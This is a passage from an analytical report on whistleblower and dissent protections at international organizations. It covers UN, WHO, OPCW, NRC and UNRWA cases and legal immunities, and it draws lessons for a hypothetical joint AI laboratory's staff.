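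UNDP refused and appointed an outside panel led by Miklós Németh, a former prime minister of Hungary. UNDP maintained that Shkurtaj's short contract had simply run out. In 2008 the panel found no retaliation and doubted his credibility. Benson then recommended paying Shkurtaj 14 months' salary because the panel had not let him answer its criticisms. The UN's tribunals later awarded him compensation for that unfairness, but not for retaliation.

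The Secretary-General narrowed the gap in November 2007 by requiring separately administered bodies such as UNDP to have an ethics office or use the Secretariat's. He also created the joint committee, now the Ethics Panel, whose Chair reviews those offices' decisions. These changes came too late for Shkurtaj, because the organization he accused had already chosen who would judge his complaint. A new laboratory would risk the same dispute if it waited until its first serious complaint to decide who judges such cases.

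James Wasserstrom's complaint fell within the Ethics Office's jurisdiction. He headed an office that oversaw public enterprises for the UN mission in Kosovo, and in 2007 he told OIOS about suspected corruption involving senior officials and a planned power station. The mission then closed his office. UN police stopped him at the border and searched his car and home, and the mission posted his photograph at its gates to keep him out. Mission officials said his office had been due to close and that they were looking into a possible conflict of interest over consulting work he had arranged.

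OIOS investigated, and in 2008 the Ethics Office concluded that the treatment had not been retaliation. Wasserstrom sued over the Ethics Office's handling of his complaint. The UN Dispute Tribunal ruled in his favour in 2012 and awarded him $50,000 in 2013, far less than he had asked for. The Appeals Tribunal overturned the award in 2014 because a majority of its judges held that he could not challenge the Ethics Office's conclusion.

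The Appeals Tribunal decided that he had challenged the wrong thing, not that the mission had treated him properly. Cronin and Afifi credit his first victory, the 2012 judgment, with prompting the UN to revise its retaliation policy. The revised policy came about ten years after the events in Kosovo.

Unlike these two, Anders Kompass never asked the Ethics Office for a ruling on retaliation. He was a Swedish diplomat by background and a director at the UN human rights office in Geneva. In July 2014 he gave French diplomats a confidential UN report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French soldiers. The soldiers were not under UN command, so France was the country that could prosecute them. The report still contained the children's names.

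The human rights office suspended Kompass in April 2015 and asked for an investigation. The High Commissioner, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, argued that passing on the names could have put the children in danger. Kompass said he had wanted the abuse to stop and had told his superior what he had done. Within weeks, the Dispute Tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension. In December 2015 an independent panel led by Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court, criticized senior UN officials for concentrating on the leak instead of the children. OIOS cleared Kompass in January 2016, and he resigned later that year, complaining that nobody had been held to account.

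Both sides had a serious point about naming the children. Kompass could have removed the names, but French investigators would eventually have needed to find the witnesses. His case also shows how much harm an investigation can do even when it ends well for the person investigated. He remained under suspicion for about nine months after he was suspended, even though he had a government's support and a diplomatic career to return to. A junior scientist would have neither unless her ministry supported her.

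Emma Reilly, a lawyer at the same human rights office, began objecting in 2013 to its practice of telling Chinese diplomats whether particular activists were due to attend the Human Rights Council. She said this endangered the activists and their families in China. In a 2017 statement, the office acknowledged that it confirmed such names, but said it did so only once accreditation was under way and when it saw no obvious security risk. The UN later maintained that the practice had ended in 2015, which Reilly disputed.

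Reilly pursued her complaint of retaliation through the Ethics Office and the alternate Chairs, and she also took her account to governments and the press. The UN dismissed her in November 2021 on the ground that she had communicated with outsiders without permission. She regarded the dismissal as punishment for exposing the practice.

The disciplinary case against Reilly depended on how she communicated her warning, not on whether the danger was real. Even if her warning was entirely right, the UN could still have charged her with breaking its rules on outside communication. The narrow exceptions for reporting outside the UN are therefore very important, because a staff member who misjudges whether she meets them risks her job, and she has to decide before any tribunal can rule.

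### Pressure from the largest contributor

The United States, the UN's largest contributor, has tried to use its funding to improve protection for whistleblowers. For years, Congress has used its annual spending laws to withhold 15 per cent of American contributions to the UN and its agencies. The State Department may release the money once it reports that the organization is applying best standards for whistleblower protection. These include protection for lawful public disclosures, reasonable time limits, access to independent judges or arbitrators, and remedies that undo the effects of proven retaliation.

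The condition has probably affected written policies. According to Cronin and Afifi, most retaliation policies in the UN system began as responses to well-known cases or to requests from member states, with the United States among the most insistent. The clearest example is WIPO, where the State Department withheld part of the US contribution in the mid-2010s after disputes over the agency's treatment of whistleblowers. By the end of 2017, the inspectors rated WIPO's policy as fully meeting every indicator for how staff can report misconduct. WIPO earns most of its income from patent and trademark fees, so embarrassment may have influenced it more than the loss of money.

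Any effect of the Secretariat's 2017 reforms on what happens to complainants is much harder to find. The Secretariat still had no external arbitration after the reforms, which was one reason the Government Accountability Project thought it fell short of the American standard. Complaints succeeded about as rarely in the Secretariat from 2021 to 2025 as they had across the UN system before the reforms.

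The condition is also weak because the State Department, which has many interests at the UN besides whistleblowers, decides whether an organization has met it. The United States has often owed the UN far more than 15 per cent of its yearly contribution for unrelated reasons, so threatening to withhold a little more over whistleblower protection puts little pressure on the organization. The founding states of a joint laboratory could avoid both weaknesses by tying part of its budget to an outside audit of how it had treated people who reported problems, including those whose complaints it had rejected.

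## Are scientists protected when they dispute a finding?

A scientist can invoke a policy against retaliation if she reports that her manager broke a rule, but usually not if she only believes that the organization reached the wrong technical conclusion. Two recent disputes of this kind reached ILOAT, one over a WHO report on the pandemic and one over a suspected chemical attack in Syria. Both scientists won modest damages, but on grounds largely unrelated to the scientific disagreement.

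### Where the policies draw the line

The UN Secretariat's policy against retaliation covers staff who report wrongdoing, but not those who report honest technical errors or disagree with management. Suppose the researcher with the missing result told her manager that he was wrong to discount the test, and he then gave her a poor appraisal. She would probably have no retaliation complaint under the UN's rules. She would have a much stronger complaint if she had reported him, with some evidence, for dropping the result to protect the schedule. A scientist who wants protection therefore has a reason to accuse a colleague of wrongdoing, even if she would rather argue with him about the finding.

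EU officials have slightly more protection. Under Article 21a of the Staff Regulations, an official who considers an order irregular, or "likely to give rise to serious difficulties", must tell her superior. If she does so in writing, the superior must reply in writing, and she can take the matter one level higher. Under the same article, she must not suffer for raising it. She does not have to allege misconduct, so the article would suit a scientist told to leave a test result out of a report. But it concerns orders, so it would not obviously help a scientist who disputes her colleagues' conclusion without having been ordered to do anything.

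American law addresses the researcher's problem more directly. Since 2012, it has protected federal employees who disclose efforts to distort, misrepresent or suppress research or technical information. The employee must reasonably believe that the effort is causing, or will cause, a serious harm such as gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Under such a rule, the researcher could report the missing result without knowing her manager's motive, but she would still need to show that somebody had suppressed it rather than judged it unreliable.

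### Zambon and the report on Italy

Francesco Zambon coordinated the team at WHO's Venice office that wrote *An Unprecedented Challenge*, a 102-page account of Italy's early response to COVID-19. The report stated that Italy had not updated its pandemic plan since 2006. WHO published it in May 2020, took it down within a day and never republished it, although WHO's scientific committee had approved the text, according to Health Policy Watch's *Transparency International Calls On World Health Assembly To Investigate Disclosures*.

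Zambon said that Ranieri Guerra, a WHO Assistant Director-General, pressed him before publication to write that Italy had updated the plan in 2016. Guerra had been a senior official at the Italian health ministry in the years when it should have revised the plan. Guerra has denied wrongdoing. Zambon refused to change the date and later reported that WHO had demoted and isolated him.

The dispute went beyond the date. Brussels Signal's *WHO withdrew critical Covid report at request of China and Italian government* (2025) quotes a message in which WHO's representative in China told Zambon to take the report down at once, saying it was inaccurate and contradicted WHO's official timeline. The outlet treats this as proof of political pressure from Beijing and Rome. The message could also have been an ordinary but brusque request to correct mistakes, though that would not explain why WHO never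 published a corrected version.

WHO's ethics office declined to protect Zambon as a whistleblower. According to Brussels Signal, the reason was that Guerra was not his direct supervisor. Zambon resigned in March 2021. WHO's Global Board of Appeal, which reviews staff grievances internally, thought he most likely qualified for protection and recommended damages and legal fees. WHO did not accept that he was a whistleblower, and he took the case to ILOAT.

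In Judgment 5000 of 6 February 2025, ILOAT dismissed Zambon's retaliation claim. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, issued with five other groups, describes the main findings. The tribunal held that Zambon had a "personal interest" in his report and so did not qualify for protection. It found no evidence of retaliation, and considered an alleged threat of dismissal irrelevant because it came before publication. It also decided that Guerra had made his public remarks about Zambon in a personal capacity. But it found that WHO should have distanced itself from those remarks, and awarded Zambon 15,000 Swiss francs for that failure.

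The groups had supported Zambon in the case, so they wrote their summary as critics. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023), which the groups filed as outside advisers to the tribunal, argued that WHO had misread its own definitions of a whistleblower and of retaliation, and that its policy fell short of international standards. ILOAT accepted the brief but declined to consider its arguments about WHO's whistleblower framework and the independence of the appeal board, because Zambon had not raised them himself. The groups call this "procedural evasion". That seems too strong, since courts commonly stop outsiders from widening a case, but the refusal does mean that ILOAT has not yet tested WHO's policy against those standards.

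Their objection about the threat is much stronger. A manager who wants to change a finding will usually apply pressure before publication, when it can still work. If a threat counts as retaliation only after the scientist has reported something, she has no protection when she most needs it. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection organisations advocate for accountability in WHO whistleblower Zambon’s case* describes Zambon as having refused to obey an unethical order. A policy could make such a refusal a protected activity, as reporting misconduct already is.

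The finding of personal interest is also troubling for scientists. The scientist who produced a result is the person most likely to notice that it has disappeared, and she will nearly always care about her own work. If caring about it makes her complaint personal, the policy excludes the best-informed witness. Protecting the public is different from protecting one's reputation, but many scientists will be doing both.

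In one respect, Zambon had an easier case than the researcher would. He alleged that a superior had asked him to put a false date in a report, and anyone could check the date against the plan. The researcher might have to argue that her manager gave too little weight to a test that experts could reasonably interpret in different ways.

### The disagreement over Douma

The OPCW enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus, in what the United States, Britain and France called a chemical attack by the Syrian government. The three countries bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. Its final report, of 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used one and that the chemical was likely chlorine. According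 to al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), the report said only that it was "possible" that the gas came from two yellow cylinders found at the scene.

Two inspectors disputed the work. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, had written most of the first draft, which ran to more than 100 pages. His superiors published a 34-page interim report in July 2018 and held back the rest for further analysis. Whelan left at the end of August, when his contract expired. After the final report came out, he objected that it omitted the opinion of German military toxicologists the team had consulted in June 2018, who by his account had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. He said it also left out evidence that chlorinated chemicals were no more abundant at the scene than in the natural environment.

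Ian Henderson, who had experience as a team leader, studied the cylinders and concluded that they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. That would suggest rebels had staged the scene.

The OPCW set out its case in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), where Henderson is "Inspector A" and Whelan is "Inspector B". According to the OPCW, Henderson played a minor supporting role and Whelan approved the interim report in writing. It also says that neither man saw the evidence from the last seven months of work, when the mission did most of its analysis and consulted three outside experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

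This is a serious reply to the claim that the inspectors knew the right answer, but it doesn't settle whether the final report should have mentioned the toxicologists, whom the team had consulted while Whelan was still a member. Whelan's draft was also less definite than some of his supporters suggest. According to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), the draft listed a non-chemical incident as one possible explanation of the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack.

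### The leaks and the inquiry

In May 2019, Henderson's assessment appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics who doubted the official account of Douma. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an inquiry in July into possible breaches of confidentiality. In October, Whelan presented his evidence under the name "Alex" to an invited panel in Brussels, and WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents in November.

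Arias put his deputy, Melono, in charge of the inquiry. Two outside investigators assisted her, according to *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* (Melono, 2020). They interviewed 29 current and former staff and outsiders, audio-recorded formal interviews when the witness agreed, and examined emails.

The OPCW report states that both inspectors refused to cooperate. Henderson declined an interview, while Whelan replied with questions and demands about the procedure and its scope, according to al-bab. Both had left the organization, but the OPCW considered that they still had a duty to help.

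The inquiry found that Henderson had hired university professors to help him after the mission's leader told him not to contact outsiders, and had given them a USB drive containing "Highly Protected" documents, the OPCW's most sensitive category. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents. Whelan had discussed protected information with staff after he left. The inquiry called both men's breaches deliberate and serious, though it did not find enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website.

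The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. Whelan describes this as punishment for supposedly contributing to the leak, but the inquiry's stated ground was that he had disclosed confidential information to people who did not need to know it.

*Highly protected OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons* (Maté, 2026) reports that the OPCW's case against Whelan counted two letters he sent to Director-General Arias in March and April 2019 as disclosures, because they contained toxicology information classified as Highly Protected. Maté is a journalist who has campaigned for the inspectors for years, but he quotes the organization's filing. An organization can reasonably insist on a secure channel for classified information, but if it treats a letter to its own head as a breach, it needs to tell former staff which channel they may use.

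In his published account, Whelan says he had offered to fly to the Netherlands to speak to Arias in person, but the chief of cabinet told him to write again. Arias eventually replied in June 2019, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. Two months later, Whelan emailed two former colleagues who had met the toxicologists with him to ask for help getting his concerns to Arias. The chief of cabinet told them that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan learned of that message only because the OPCW submitted it to ILOAT.

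### What ILOAT decided, and what it did not

Whelan challenged the censure, and ILOAT ruled in his favour after about six years of proceedings. A link in the copy of Maté's article published by TRANSCEND, a peace-research network, identifies the ruling as Judgment 5122. According to al-bab, the ruling dates from about November 2025, but almost nobody noticed it until the end of April 2026.

The tribunal held that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal set aside the organization's decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded Whelan €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. Whelan had at first sought €350,000. Almassian, who supports Whelan, and al-bab, which does not, both acknowledge that the ruling was based on the disciplinary procedure and did not decide what happened at Douma.

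Maté, who supports Whelan, emphasizes the filing in which the OPCW stated that the information from the toxicologists "was not included in the Final Report". He calls this an admission that the organization buried critical evidence. The quoted passage confirms that the public report left the information out, as Whelan had complained, but it does not explain why or describe what the toxicologists concluded. Maté's account of their conclusions comes from leaked documents.

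Others regard the judgment as a technicality whose importance activists have exaggerated. Al-bab, the website of the former *Guardian* journalist Brian Whitaker, points out that in 2023 a second OPCW team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter for the attack. That team consulted another toxicologist, who found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté replies that this expert worked from selected witness accounts and did not address the foam on the victims' mouths, which the Germans had thought inconsistent with chlorine.

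The 2023 report makes the official conclusion more probable because a separate team reached a compatible finding. The OPCW could still have handled its dissenters badly, even if it was right about the attack. ILOAT's judgment supports that criticism, but only as to the disciplinary process. It creates no right to dissent, and Whelan would presumably have lost if the OPCW had charged him properly and proved the charges in a fair process.

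### When the evidence is secret

The OPCW has good reasons for secrecy. Its inspectors enter chemical plants and military sites, and states would be less willing to admit them if trade or military secrets got out. For this reason, the organization's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2019) describes protecting information as essential to inspection. In Syria, secrecy also protected witnesses and outside experts.

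The same rules make it hard for a dissenter to persuade anyone outside, because he has promised not to disclose the evidence he needs. The organization can describe his objection as unsupported if he withholds that evidence, but if he discloses it, the dispute becomes one about the breach. He may also be unable to consult colleagues, because only those with a need to know may see the material. Arias told member states that the two inspectors' views were "not backed by evidence" and that the inspectors had incomplete information. That may have been true, but a manager could say the same of almost any dissenter in an organization that divides information among teams.

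Test results showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen might be among the laboratory's most closely guarded documents. The researcher could not prove her point by publishing the prompts and answers without releasing dangerous information. Her dissent could succeed only if someone with access to the full record and no stake in the training run had the authority to examine it.

A sincere dissent can also serve a government's interests. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, took up the Douma dispute quickly. According to al-bab, Russia sent the OPCW a letter in April 2019 with points about the cylinders that closely resembled Henderson's, some weeks before his assessment became public. Henderson later gave his account to members of the UN Security Council, with a written statement that the Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers* treats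 as evidence of a cover-up. In April 2020, the Syrian Mission to the OPCW's *Note Verbal* (2020) asked the organization to answer a list of questions about the inquiry and to publish the questions.

Scientists cannot choose who quotes them, so none of this makes the inspectors insincere. But this does give managers a reason to see a colleague as an adversary, and it may make other colleagues afraid to agree with him in public. Staff can suspect managers too. Whelan noticed that the chief of cabinet who controlled his access to Arias had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria. In a joint laboratory, where member states might disagree about whether to continue a training run, both kinds of suspicion would be hard to avoid.

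### A procedure for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had a formal process for differing professional opinions since 1980. Staff can use it to challenge an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy question related to the agency's work, without having to accuse anyone. Allegations of misconduct go to the Inspector General instead.

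An NRC employee should first try to resolve the matter informally. If that fails, she files a written statement of the prevailing view, her own view and the consequences she foresees if the agency does not change course. Once the agency accepts the statement, a senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list she proposes. The panel reviews the evidence and reports to the manager, who decides in writing. The agency has aimed to reach that decision in about 120 days. The employee then has a few weeks to appeal to the agency's top career official, the Executive Director for Operations. The rules forbid retaliation, and she can ask the NRC to publish the file when the case closes.

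Staff can also object earlier. Since 2006, the NRC has had a "non-concurrence" process for employees who disagree with a draft document they helped to prepare or have to approve. Managers must respond in writing before they complete the document, and the objection stays with the record. This process would suit the case of the missing result, because the people approving the training run could see the disagreement before they decided.

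Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, used both routes. He believed that new information about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence. He filed a non-concurrence and then, in July 2013, a differing professional opinion. The agency rejected the opinion in May 2014 and his appeal in September, concluding that the plant could withstand shaking from those faults. The Associated Press had reported on his confidential submission in August, before the agency published the case file.

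Peck lost, but he got written reasons from people who had read the technical record, and the public could eventually compare the two sides. The case took 14 months. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer who raised concerns in the early 1990s about leaks from cracked steam generator tubes, waited about a decade for a full independent review. In 2001, the agency's advisory committee of outside experts found merit in some of his points. Even a late answer may be useful for a reactor, which can run for forty years or more. But a laboratory could finish training a model and release it before a panel reached a decision, even if the panel met its four-month target.

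The NRC's procedure has not removed the fear of speaking up. Staff file only a handful of differing opinions in a typical year. In surveys and an internal study during the 2010s, some employees who had raised differing views reported poorer appraisals or exclusion from work, and many others doubted that the process was effective. These self-reports from a small group don't establish how often retaliation occurred, but they suggest that managers can resent employees for objecting even while accepting their right to object.

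International scientific bodies have adopted only parts of this approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER do not appear to publish a comparable procedure for their own staff. Under the rules of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reports should represent differing scientific views where appropriate. This helps readers see a disagreement, but it does not protect the jobs of the scientists who write the reports, who are mostly volunteers employed elsewhere.

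An informal equivalent exists in large physics experiments, where members can take their names off a paper. In 2011, the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos sent from CERN to a laboratory in Italy seemed to have travelled faster than light. Some members thought the announcement premature and did not sign the first paper. The team later traced the error mainly to a loose fibre-optic cable. The dissenters could signal their doubts without accusing anyone or revealing data. They could do this because the paper was public and listed its authors, whereas an internal report to the managers approving a training run might be unpublished and list no authors.

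## Can a home government punish staff for what they say?

Governments have punished their own nationals for what they said or did in international service, and still can. The law protects an official mainly from lawsuits and prosecutions over her official words, and only if the head of her organization defends her. If the organization gives in to a government and dismisses her, a tribunal can make it pay compensation. But no staff tribunal can order her government to return her passport or give her back her old job.

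### What the law promises

Article 100 of the UN Charter binds both staff and governments, but the UN can discipline only its staff. Güldoğan (2026) reported in August that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, was dealing with allegations that a senior employee had passed confidential UN papers to Israeli diplomats in 2014 and 2015, while working for another UN agency. The allegations rest on emails from a hacked archive and remain unproven. A UN spokesman said that such conduct, if it happened, would be inconsistent with staff duties, which are "international, not national". If the diplomats had asked for the papers, their government would arguably have broken Article 100 too.

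Functional immunity gives officials more definite protection. UN officials have it under Section 18 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, but the Secretary-General can waive it without their consent. Only the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's immunity.

Under the Convention, experts on UN missions keep this immunity after the mission ends. It has no such provision for officials, but lawyers generally treat their immunity as lasting too, because it attaches to the official act and not to the job. A researcher who had gone home could therefore still claim immunity for a report she wrote while she served, though she would need her former employer's support.

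The immunity also applies against the official's own country. In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989), the International Court of Justice noted that the Convention gives a government's delegates to the UN no immunity against that government, but sets no such limit for officials or experts. The Court reasoned that officials and experts must be independent of every state, including their own.

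States can opt out of parts of this protection by entering reservations. Canada, Laos, Nepal, Thailand, Turkey and the United States entered reservations about the privileges of officials who are their own nationals or residents. The main American reservations for officials concern tax and national service, not speech. A state joining an AI laboratory could make a broader reservation, so the researcher would have to check both the laboratory's treaty and her own country's reservations to it.

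### A travel permit and four lawsuits

The Court's 1989 opinion concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom a UN human rights body had asked to write a report on human rights and young people. When the body met in Geneva in August 1987, neither Mazilu nor the report was there. Romania said he had suffered a heart attack. Mazilu later wrote that he had been in hospital but was willing to travel, and that the authorities had forced him out of his government posts and refused him a travel permit. He also said a foreign ministry commission had asked him to give up the report voluntarily, and that he and his family were under strong pressure.

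Romania replied that this was an internal matter between a citizen and his government and that nobody from the UN could visit him. Another Romanian, whom the government had nominated to the same UN body, offered to write the report instead.

The International Court of Justice held unanimously that the Convention applied to Mazilu. It did not decide whether Romania had violated his immunity because, according to its own summary, it had been asked only whether the Convention applied. Romania had also refused in advance to treat the Court's opinions on the Convention as decisive. Mazilu got his text to Geneva through various channels, and the UN circulated it in July 1989. A revolution overthrew the Romanian government a week after the Court's opinion and probably helped him more than the opinion did.

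Malaysia's government did little to stop private lawsuits against Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 he gave a magazine an interview about certain cases in Malaysian courts. Companies and others who felt defamed brought four lawsuits, one for 100 million Malaysian dollars (about US$40 million at the time). The Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken in his official role, but a Malaysian judge treated the certificate as a mere opinion and ordered him to pay costs. The country's highest court called him "an unpaid, part-time provider of information".

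The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), issued three and a half years after the interview, decided for Cumaraswamy by 14 votes to one. The Secretary-General's finding that someone acted officially creates a presumption that national courts may set aside only for "the most compelling reasons". The government must inform its courts of the finding, and the courts must decide the question of immunity first. The Court also held that Cumaraswamy should not bear any costs the Malaysian courts imposed on him.

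Both men were experts on mission, not UN staff. The difference probably matters little, because the Court's reasoning about a person's own state also covered officials, and its description of the Secretary-General's role referred to UN "agents" in general.

The presumption would be valuable to the researcher if the head of the laboratory said she had spoken officially. If he said nothing, or said she had acted privately, she would have very little to show a judge.

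### The loyalty investigations

In the autumn of 1952, a US Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury in New York questioned American UN staff about Communist ties. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination. The American government could not dismiss UN officials, but it could accuse them of disloyalty and press the UN to act. Secretary-General Trygve Lie asked three jurists for advice. They told him that Americans who refused to answer such questions on that ground were unfit for UN employment, and he dismissed staff who had refused.

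In January 1953, President Truman ordered investigations of American UN staff and applicants, with the results to go to the Secretary-General. Trygve Lie, who then held that post, let the FBI fingerprint staff inside UN headquarters. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, ended the practice later that year.

Twenty-one of the dismissed staff took their cases to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, the predecessor of today's UN tribunals, and eleven won. The Tribunal held that relying on a constitutional right was not the serious misconduct needed for summary dismissal. It ordered the UN to reinstate four of the eleven, but Hammarskjöld declined, so they received money instead. The awards to all eleven totaled about $180,000.

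The United States opposed paying the awards, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse. In its 1954 opinion, the Court said the Assembly could not, because it had created a real court whose judgments bound the organization. The Assembly then arranged payment.

Something similar happened at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Its American Director-General, Luther Evans, declined to renew the contracts of Americans who would not cooperate with President Eisenhower's loyalty board. ILOAT ruled for the staff in 1955. It held that the head of an international organization disregards his duty of independence if he helps carry out one member state's policy. UNESCO's governing board questioned whether the tribunal had jurisdiction over fixed-term contracts that had expired, and the Court found in 1956 that it did.

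The judgments upheld the principle, and officials received compensation, but the screening of Americans continued for another three decades. It weakened only in the 1980s, when American courts held that it violated freedom of speech, including in a case brought by a doctor who had sought work with the WHO.

These officials lost their jobs for staying silent before a national inquiry, whereas UN staff today can be dismissed for refusing to answer OIOS. A researcher might face conflicting orders if her government told her to describe the laboratory's work and the laboratory told her not to.

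### A secondment that ended in asylum

Vladimir Yakimetz came to the UN in New York in 1977 on secondment from the Soviet government. His superiors rated him highly, and the UN extended his five-year contract to December 1983. In February 1983, he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet government posts. The UN soon barred him from its headquarters and put him on leave.

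Yakimetz's head of department recommended him for a permanent appointment, but the UN let his contract expire, telling him that the contract had rested on a secondment from his national civil service. Two months before he requested asylum, the General Assembly had decided that staff with five years of good service should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent post. Yakimetz argued that the UN had given him no such consideration.

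The UN's tribunal accepted the Secretary-General's assurance that he had considered the matter. In its 1987 opinion, the International Court of Justice found no ground to overturn that judgment. Three judges dissented on whether the tribunal had made a legal error.

The Soviet government had power over Yakimetz because his UN contract depended on his secondment from a post he held at home. Once he gave up that post, he had to rely on the UN being willing to hire him in his own right. He had not reported wrongdoing, but an official who angered her ministry by doing so would be in much the same position when her contract ran out.

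The UN's tribunal was stricter in 1990, in a case about three Chinese language staff whose government wanted them to return. It found that they had not been on secondment, so the UN could not require their government's consent to keep them. A government's power over its nationals on the UN staff therefore depends partly on their paperwork, which they may not have read closely.

### The vote against Bustani

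José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the OPCW. In 2000, the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second four-year term. In March 2002, the United States asked the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, to call on him to resign. Its complaints included poor financial management and damage to staff morale. The motion fell far short of the required two thirds of all members, with 17 votes in favor, five against and 18 abstentions.

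The United States then requested a special session of all the member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, points out that the vote needed a two-thirds majority only of members present and voting. Abstentions did not count, so the motion passed even though slightly fewer than half of the 98 states taking part supported his removal.

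Bustani took his case to ILOAT, which set his dismissal aside in July 2003 in *Judgment No. 2232*. He claimed that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal recorded this claim without ruling on it, but found that the member states had acted at Washington's "insistent request". Bustani has said that the real reason for his dismissal was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was considering war.

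The OPCW argued that no tribunal could review a vote of its member states because the vote was a political decision. ILOAT held that ending an official's appointment is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political. It reasoned that if states could remove the head of an organization whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". It accepted that states might dismiss an official for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

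Bustani did not ask for his job back. He received his salary up to May 2005, minus what the OPCW had already paid him on dismissal, plus €50,000 in moral damages. His successor had been in office for about a year when he won the award.

Member states are unlikely to hold a special session about a junior scientist. But the head of the laboratory would decide whether to assert her immunity, knowing that the same states could remove him and pay damages later. A founding treaty could make his removal harder by requiring an independent finding of misconduct before any vote.

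### Dismissal on a state's evidence

In January 2024, Israel accused staff of the UN Relief and Works Agency (UNRWA), which serves Palestinian refugees, of taking part in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. On 26 January, before any investigation, UNRWA dismissed several of them, including Abdel Rahman Abu Awad, a teacher in Gaza. Although Israel was not his home government, his case shows how a state can get an official dismissed through an accusation that his employer cannot check.

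The donors' response made the accusation much more powerful. The United States and others suspended about $450 million in funding, according to Arab News. Philippe Lazzarini, then head of UNRWA, later called the dismissals "reverse due process", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN tribunal says UNRWA lacked sufficient evidence to dismiss aid worker*. He said he had acted to keep the agency operating.

OIOS investigated 19 accused staff. It found no evidence against one and too little against nine. For the other nine, including Abu Awad, it reported that the evidence could indicate involvement "if authenticated and corroborated". But Israel kept the originals, and OIOS could not authenticate the material independently. The investigators met Israeli officials but did not interview any of the accused, citing safety and security.

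The UNRWA Dispute Tribunal, the agency's own staff court, found insufficient evidence to justify dismissing Abu Awad, whom Israel accused of being a Hamas platoon commander. He denied the accusation, and the tribunal could not determine whether the allegations were true. Arab News dates the judgment to 11 November 2026. The evidence included recorded calls to a phone number "associated" with him, but nobody explained the association or confirmed that he was the speaker. Yeni Şafak reports that witnesses placed him on an UNRWA staff bus on the day in question. The tribunal also noted a case of mistaken identity involving a cloned SIM card.

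The tribunal ordered UNRWA to rescind the dismissal or pay a year's salary, and to pay $5,000 for moral harm in either case. UNRWA is considering an appeal.

The agency faced a dilemma because keeping the accused staff at work would have been dangerous if the allegations were true, and without donors it might not have been able to feed people. But it could have suspended the accused staff on pay while OIOS investigated. An interview would also have let Abu Awad answer the allegations, although he might have found it hard to rebut evidence he could not see.

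UNRWA dismissed more staff in Gaza in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. The agency said that it was reducing safety risks to the refugees it serves. It stressed that Israel had provided no evidence and that it was not endorsing Israel's claims by dismissing the staff. Its staff union objected to the lack of a fair process.

An intelligence service could similarly accuse the researcher, for instance of spying for another member state, and might well refuse to reveal how it knew. The Abu Awad judgment suggests that a tribunal would expect the laboratory to have evidence of its own, but the tribunal would rule only after she had lost her job and probably her access to the missing result.

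### Iraqi scientists and the inspectors

Before the 2003 Iraq war, the UN tried to arrange safe interviews with scientists whose government might kill them for talking. The scientists worked for Iraq, so UN staff rules did not apply to them. Instead, the Security Council required Iraq, in Resolution 1441 of 8 November 2002, to give UN inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency access to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could hold interviews without Iraqi officials present, at a place of their choice, and could take people abroad with their families.

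Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. On 27 January 2003, he told the Council that his inspectors had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews. None had agreed to speak without an Iraqi official present, except at the office that supervised Iraq's dealings with the inspectors. Iraq promised to encourage people to accept private interviews. By 7 March, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. It held only a few more private interviews before the inspectors left on 18 March, and none took place abroad.

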